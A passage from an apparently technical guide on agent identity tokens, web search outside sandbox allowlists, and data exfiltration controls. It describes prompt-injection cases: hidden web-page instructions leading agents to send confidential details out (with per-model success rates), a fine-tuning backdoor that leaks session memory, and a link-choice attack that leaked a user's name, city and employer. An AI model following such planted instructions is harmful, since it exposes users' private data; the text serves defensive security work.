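The sign ∧ means "and", so one failed condition is enough to refuse the request. Now suppose that five requests arrive from the same Cursor address:

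| Sender | Audience | Team | Age of token | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's agent | `https://reports.example` | 123 | 1 minute | Accepted |
| A stranger's agent | `https://reports.example` | 456 | 1 minute | Refused, wrong team |
| The company's agent, with a token for AWS | `sts.amazonaws.com` | 123 | 1 minute | Refused, wrong audience |
| A thief with a copy of the first token | `https://reports.example` | 123 | 2 minutes | Accepted |
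| The same thief, later | `https://reports.example` | 123 | 7 minutes | Refused, expired |

A source-address allowlist would have treated all five the same, but a valid token for team 123 rules out the stranger's agent unless someone has copied the token.

The service can also stop the thief's first attempt by recording each token's unique number and accepting it only once. The agent then needs a new token for every request. Cursor allows each agent at most 30 tokens a minute, so this suits a service that the agent calls only occasionally.

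The company has to limit the rule to its own team, because Cursor signs tokens for all its customers. Cursor's sample policy for AWS accepts the subject `user:*`, which matches any Cursor user's agent, so a stranger who knew the AWS role's name could satisfy it. Cursor tells customers to tighten the sample. AWS can check only the subject and the audience, so the agent has to request a token with its team as the subject, and the policy then accepts only `team_id:123`.

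In Claude Tag, Agent Proxy can present a signed token to some services instead of adding a stored key. Anthropic warns in its *Identity token reference* that the signature proves only that Anthropic issued the token, so the service must also check the organisation. The token identifies the organisation and the agent for one Slack channel, but not the person who made the request. It expires after ten minutes, and Anthropic cannot revoke it sooner.

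Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, also identifies the user. Its documentation lists claims for the organisation, the session and the requesting user's email address. Cursor recommends using a permanent user number rather than an email address in access rules, because email addresses can change.

Even a session token does not show which program requested it. On Cursor's machines, any program that can reach the socket can get a token, including a harmful package that the agent has installed. Cursor therefore advises customers to grant only the access they would give to everything in the session.

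### When the right agent follows the wrong instructions

Prompt injection does not change an agent's identity, so a request the agent makes because of a hidden instruction passes every identity check. It carries a genuine token from the right team and session and reaches the reporting service through the approved route.

HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* lists the agent as "high-trust" and cryptographically verified, but also as susceptible to prompt injection. Both can be true because the signature verifies only where the request came from. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares identifying an agent to learning who is at the door, which does not settle whether to open it.

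Meunier and Major mention that an agent could add a statement of its purpose to a request and sign that too. The signature would show that nobody had altered the statement in transit. But a manipulated agent could sign a false purpose, or sincerely describe the attacker's task as its own.

The service therefore has to limit what a correctly identified agent can do. The reporting service could let team 123 read monthly totals but not individual records and require a person's approval for large exports. The session number in Cursor's token also lets the company find the run that made a suspicious request and stop that agent without blocking the rest of the team.

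## Web search that runs outside the allowlist

An egress allowlist applies to connections that leave the sandbox, but model providers commonly offer web search as a server-side tool, which runs on their own servers. An agent whose commands can reach only one package registry may therefore still be able to search the web.

### A search in Claude Tag

Suppose a developer asks Claude Tag in Slack whether a library has a known security flaw. According to Anthropic, the search takes this route:

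1. The model writes a search query.
2. The query reaches Anthropic's search tool in the same way as the rest of the session's model traffic.
3. Anthropic's servers run the search and return text from the matching pages.
4. The model reads this text, then answers or chooses another tool.

Agent Proxy's rules do not apply to web search, so none of the three allow layers can block it. Claude should be able to search even from a channel with no domain entries and an environment set to None.

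Unlike a web search, opening a page sends a request from the sandbox, so some allow layer has to permit the host, whether a user pasted the link or a search returned it. Claude can therefore quote a page from its search results and then report that it cannot open the same page. Anthropic tells administrators to fix this by adding a domain entry or changing the environment.

An organisation's web search setting on claude.ai controls Claude's chat product but not Claude Tag, so an organisation that has turned search off there may still have it in Slack.

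### Search and page fetching in Claude Desktop

When a company runs Claude Desktop with a model from another cloud provider or through its own gateway, Anthropic offers several ways to search the web. In provider-side search, the model provider runs the query while it processes the model's request. With the built-in search server, the desktop app sends the query to a search company (Brave, Tavily or Exa) or to a server that the customer runs. The built-in server works with every model provider, including Amazon Bedrock.

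The app's egress allowlist covers neither search method, because provider-side search runs on the provider's machines and the built-in server runs in the app itself, outside the sandbox.

A company firewall can block the built-in server's searches because they go to a separate host, such as `api.search.brave.com`. Provider-side queries travel inside the encrypted connection to the model, so a firewall that does not decrypt that connection can stop them only by blocking the model too.

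Claude Desktop fetches pages differently depending on the type of session. In Cowork and Chat, the app checks the host and any redirect target against the allowlist before it sends the request. If the list is missing or empty, the app refuses every fetch.

In Code sessions, the same list lets Claude Code fetch from the listed hosts without asking, but it does not block other hosts. New Code sessions start in Auto mode, in which Claude Code does not ask before fetching from unlisted hosts either. An administrator who tests the list in Chat could therefore wrongly assume that it also protects Code sessions. To protect those sessions, they can require approval for every fetch or remove the tool.

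Claude Code also checks with Anthropic whether each host is on a blocklist, and blocks the fetch if it gets no answer. This check reveals to Anthropic which hosts the agent visits, but an administrator can turn it off.

| Product | Where a search runs | Where a page fetch runs | What limits the fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | Anthropic's servers | The sandbox | Agent Proxy's allow layers |
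| Claude Desktop, Cowork and Chat | The model provider or the desktop app | The desktop app | The egress allowlist |
| Claude Desktop, Code | The model provider or the desktop app | Claude Code's fetch tool | Approval rules and Anthropic's blocklist |
| Claude API | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers | Domain filters and a rule about the address's origin |

A company can also route Claude Desktop's fetches through its own MCP server. That server then controls which hosts Claude can read, including private addresses, and the egress allowlist no longer limits fetches in any type of session.

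### What a query can give away

A search can reveal private data to the search backend, help an attacker obtain that data, or bring an attacker's text to the model. These effects have different requirements:

| Effect | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The search backend sees private data | The model puts the data in a query and the search runs |
| An attacker receives the data | The attacker can also read that query, or the agent sends the data in another request that the attacker can read |
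| Untrusted text reaches the model | The results contain text that an outsider wrote |

The search backend can receive private data even when no one attacks the agent. If a law firm's agent searches for a client's name together with the company the client secretly plans to buy, the search provider learns something confidential. The model provider sees the query too, because its model wrote it, but when a customer uses Claude through Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic does not receive the queries.

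A short secret easily fits into a query. Take a random 128-bit access key written in hexadecimal, where each character represents four bits. Its length is

128 / 4 = 32 characters.

The sample query in Anthropic's *Server tools*, "latest quantum computing breakthroughs", is 38 characters long. Sending a one-megabyte file through search would take 5,000 queries of 200 characters each.

The model provider and the search backend then have the key, but an attacker still has to get it. Websites that appear in the results don't normally receive the query. The attacker would need to run the search backend, gain access to logs that contain the query, or have the agent send the key in a second request, such as a page fetch from the attacker's own site. The rules for fetching pages therefore matter more here than the length of a query.

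An attacker can more easily get untrusted text into the results, since this only requires publishing a page that matches what the agent is likely to search for. The text can't send anything by itself, but it can contain instructions for the agent to use its other tools.

An agent that reads a company's internal documents and can upload files to a shared host already has two of the three dangerous properties. If outsiders cannot write to those documents, they have no obvious way to give the agent instructions. Web search adds the third property, text from strangers, which could include instructions to upload the documents to the shared host. This attack can work even if the search query carries no data.

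### Pluto Security's fetch tests

Pluto Security wanted to know whether Claude Tag's server-side search could bypass default deny. Agent Proxy does not check searches, so the testers saw search as a possible way to move data out.

The first attempt was a page fetch with a disguised address. Claude refused, treating the disguise as a sign of attempted exfiltration. The refusal was encouraging, but the attempt tested the model's judgement and not the network rules.

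The testers then asked Claude to summarize an ordinary-looking page on an unlisted host they controlled. This time Claude tried to open the page, and Agent Proxy returned a 403 before any content loaded. The page contained a unique token, which never appeared in Claude's reply. The network export recorded the refusal and showed that the request carried no credential.

Pluto concluded that an attacker cannot get data out of Claude Tag by putting the data in an address on an unlisted host and having Claude Tag "read" that address. The tests support this conclusion as long as no allow layer covers the host.

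Pluto Security also argues that plain search is not an exfiltration path, because it "returns result snippets rather than acting as an outbound channel". This argument is based on how the tool works, since Pluto's reported tests cover page fetches and shell commands but not a search query with planted data.

That reasoning is sound if the attacker cannot read queries sent to the backend and the search tool cannot open a URL that the model writes. But a query still sends data to the backend, so a company that must keep client names from every outside party cannot treat search as harmless.

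Pluto tells administrators to assume that the agent can reach the open web regardless of the allowlist, and to consider this when deciding what data the agent may hold. This fits Pluto's view of exfiltration, because an agent can read the web through search without being able to send data to a stranger's site.

### A search tool that opened pages

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict Pluto. The researchers built an agent with access to a fictional company's knowledge base and a tool they call web search. A web page contained a hidden instruction for the agent to find a confidential project detail and send it to the researchers' server. An attack counted as successful if the detail reached the server.

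The researchers tested 28 models. They wrote the hidden instruction in 89 ways and used each in 12 forms, one of which was the unmodified original. The others included rewording, a Hindi translation, encoded text and invisible characters. Each model therefore faced

89 × 12 = 1,068 attacks.

| Success rate | Models |
|---|---|
| 72.4% | Grok 4 |
| 29.1% | Mercury |
| 28.3% | Qwen3 235B |
| 14.8% | Llama 4 Scout |
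| 10.1% | Llama 4 Maverick |
| 1.0% to 8.2% | 13 models, including Claude 3 Haiku (6.0%) and GPT-4.1 nano (1.2%) |
| 0.1% to 0.7% | Four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.2%) |
| 0.0% | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano |

Across all models, the unmodified instructions worked best, with a success rate above 12%. Disguising them usually made them harder for models to follow. Rall and colleagues suggest that disguises would be more useful against a system with an additional filter, which their agent lacked.

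Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and the attack's success rate among models of known size. They think that training against conflicting instructions matters more than size. All the models tested are now at least a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Each model saw each attack only once, but a real attacker can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

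1 − (1 − p)^n.

At Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of 1.4%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses an instruction once will often refuse it again. Still, a low rate per attempt does not make the model a reliable barrier.

The apparent contradiction with Pluto comes from the word "search". Rall and colleagues built a tool that retrieved text from web addresses, which in Claude Tag's terms is a page fetch. The researchers sent the agent straight to the hostile page instead of having it find the page through a search engine. The agent then put the confidential detail into a second address and requested that address from the researchers' server.

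Agent Proxy would have refused the second request unless an allow layer covered the researchers' server. The experiment had no such control, so it measured how often the models' own judgement failed. It shows that data can leave through a fetch to a freely chosen address, but not that data can leave through a plain search.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies a different attacker, one who tampers with the model during fine-tuning. The altered agent reads private information from the session's memory and sends it out through retrieval or search tools, which have broad outbound access and send HTTP requests to many outside sources.

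An operator therefore can't judge a tool's risk by its name. A tool that sends every query to one fixed search engine gives an attacker few ways to extract data, but one that also opens any address the model writes can send data directly to the attacker.

### Where a fetched address may come from

Anthropic added a web fetch tool to its API in September 2025 and warned about the risk of exfiltration, in a passage quoted in *Claude API* (Willison, 2025). The tool runs on Anthropic's servers, so a sandbox's allowlist does not limit it. Anthropic reduced the risk by restricting where the URLs that Claude fetches can come from.

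In Claude's chat product, the intended rule was that an address must come from the user or from search results. Let U be the set of addresses the user has entered and S the set that searches have returned. Claude may fetch an address x only if

x ∈ U ∪ S.

Suppose a search returns `https://shop.example/prices`, which Claude can then open. If Claude follows a hidden instruction to add the user's home town to the end of the address, the tool refuses the new address because it is in neither set. The check doesn't depend on Claude resisting the instruction.

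On 9 July 2026, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) reported a gap in this protection. Ayush Paul, a developer who had been studying the memory systems of AI assistants, tested the chat product on claude.ai, where Claude can read a daily summary of the user's conversations and search older ones. Claude therefore often knows a good deal about the user.

The fetch tool also accepted links that it found in pages it had already fetched. If F is the set of those links, the rule in practice was

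x ∈ U ∪ S ∪ F.

Claude couldn't write its own addresses, but it could choose which links to open on a page. The page's owner chose the links and could see which ones Claude opened, so Claude's choices could reveal private information. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer this way. The conversation looked normal, and the attack needed no code execution or unusual connector.

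The design wrongly treated a link on a stranger's page like a link from the user. The rule stopped the model from writing data into an address, but the model could still convey information by choosing which existing address to fetch.

Anthropic closed the gap by stopping Claude in chat from following links in pages it had fetched. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, so it did not pay Paul a bounty. Willison, who had admired the original rule, reported the fix on 15 July.

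The repaired rule makes browsing less convenient, because Claude can't move from page to page unless the user or a search supplies each address. Some risk remains, since a site's owner can still see which of its pages Claude opens from search results. But those pages must already be in the search engine's index, and the owner can't give Claude new links during a conversation.

The API's default rule did not change in the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* listed earlier fetches among the permitted sources, and the Chinese edition from November, *Web fetch 工具*, still does. Developers who want the stricter rule can set `url_sources` to accept addresses from searches but not from fetched pages.

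The API also accepts addresses from the results of tools the developer runs, including results that repeat text Claude wrote. For example, if Claude composes an address and passes it to a program that prints its input, the rule can then accept that address. Developers can prevent this by excluding that tool, or all of their own tools, as a source of addresses.

The November version also rejects a web address that appears to contain a password or access key, unless the same credential is in the system prompt or a user's message. This protects recognisable secrets, but not details such as a home town or an employer's name, which look like ordinary text. Addresses cannot exceed 250 characters, which limits how much data one request can carry but leaves room for a 32-character key.

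Anthropic acknowledged in June that some risk remained. It advised developers concerned about exfiltration to disable fetching, limit the number of fetches, or allow only domains they knew to be safe.

### Controls on search

The sandbox's allowlist does not cover server-side search, so an operator has to control it in other ways. Some options restrict the outgoing query, some restrict the incoming text, and some restrict neither.

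| Control | Outgoing query | Incoming text |
|---|---|---|
| Disable search | No query leaves | No search results arrive |
| Use cached results | The provider still receives it | Comes from a stored copy |
| Filter domains | The backend still receives it | Comes only from permitted sites |
| Use a private index | Stays off outside search engines | Comes only from indexed documents |
| Approve each query | A person can stop it | Unrestricted after approval |
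| Log queries | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |

Disabling search is the surest option for an agent that doesn't need current information. In Claude Desktop, an administrator can add `WebSearch` to the list of disabled tools, which also turns off the built-in search server. Users can block search for themselves, but they can undo this at any time.

Google Cloud disables Claude's web search by default for projects that belong to an organisation. Until an administrator allows it, any request that includes the search tool returns an error. Google told customers using certain model versions to add the permission to keep search working from 2 December 2026. The default is safe, but a program that always includes the search tool will fail until someone changes the program or the policy.

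Turning search off leaves other routes to the web open. Shell commands can still reach whatever the allowlist permits, and fetch tools and connectors have their own rules.

OpenAI turned on web search in local Codex in January 2026 and made cached results the default. In this mode, Codex reads stored copies of pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. Users could switch to live results or turn search off, and the default became live if they gave Codex full access to the computer. An operator who wants cached results should therefore set that mode explicitly.

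With cached results, a site's owner does not see when an agent reads a page and cannot change the page for one reader. This prevents what Paul's site did, which was to show hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. However, an index can still contain hostile text that the crawler collected earlier, and OpenAI still receives every query.

A cache that only speeds up fetching does not give the same protection. Anthropic's fetch tool uses cached pages by default but contacts the site when it has no copy. An address containing a secret would almost certainly not be in the cache, so only the rule about the address's origin would stop that request.

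Domain filters limit which sites the results come from. In the Claude API, a developer can list either allowed or blocked domains for each tool. For example, an agent that needs programming help could search only `docs.python.org`. This makes prompt injection less likely if the site's owner controls its content, but results from a shared host such as github.com can still contain text from strangers. The filter also doesn't remove private data from the query.

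Domain entries in the API use a different syntax from Claude Tag's. An entry for `example.com` also covers its subdomains, and `*.example.com` causes an error. An entry for the search tool can include a path, such as `example.com/blog`, but an entry with a path never matches a page fetch. Such an entry permits no fetches in a list of allowed domains, but it makes a list of blocked domains fail open because it blocks no fetches.

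A private index is a collection of documents that the company selects and searches on its own server. Claude Desktop can send queries to such a server and uses at most ten results, each with up to 600 characters of text. No outside search engine receives the query, although the model provider still does.

The company also controls which documents the agent can find. But if it indexes support tickets or emails, the results can contain instructions from strangers, and 600 characters is more than enough for an instruction. The company has to keep the index up to date, and the agent will miss anything that isn't in it.

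A person can also check queries before they leave. Anthropic offers a search tool that works this way, with guidance for agencies that handle sensitive data. Claude shows the user the exact query, which goes to Brave only if the user approves it, and nobody can turn off this step. The user can catch an obvious name or key, but may miss a disguised one, especially after approving many harmless searches. The method also does not suit agents that work unattended. For instance, when a Claude Desktop user requires approval for each search, a scheduled task in automatic mode skips the search and continues.

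Logs help the company investigate a search after it has run. Claude Desktop can send a record of each search to the company's monitoring system, but the record includes the query's text only if an administrator enables an extra setting. Even then, the app may shorten long queries. The built-in search server logs a separate event with the query's length but never its text. Unusually long queries can be spotted this way, but a 32-character key wouldn't make a query long enough to stand out.

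The Claude API includes the search query in its response, so a developer's program can store it. In Claude Tag, searches do not pass through Agent Proxy, so an administrator should look for them in the session transcripts rather than in the network export.

Query logs need protection as well. If the model puts a secret in a search, the log keeps a copy that anyone with access to the log can read.
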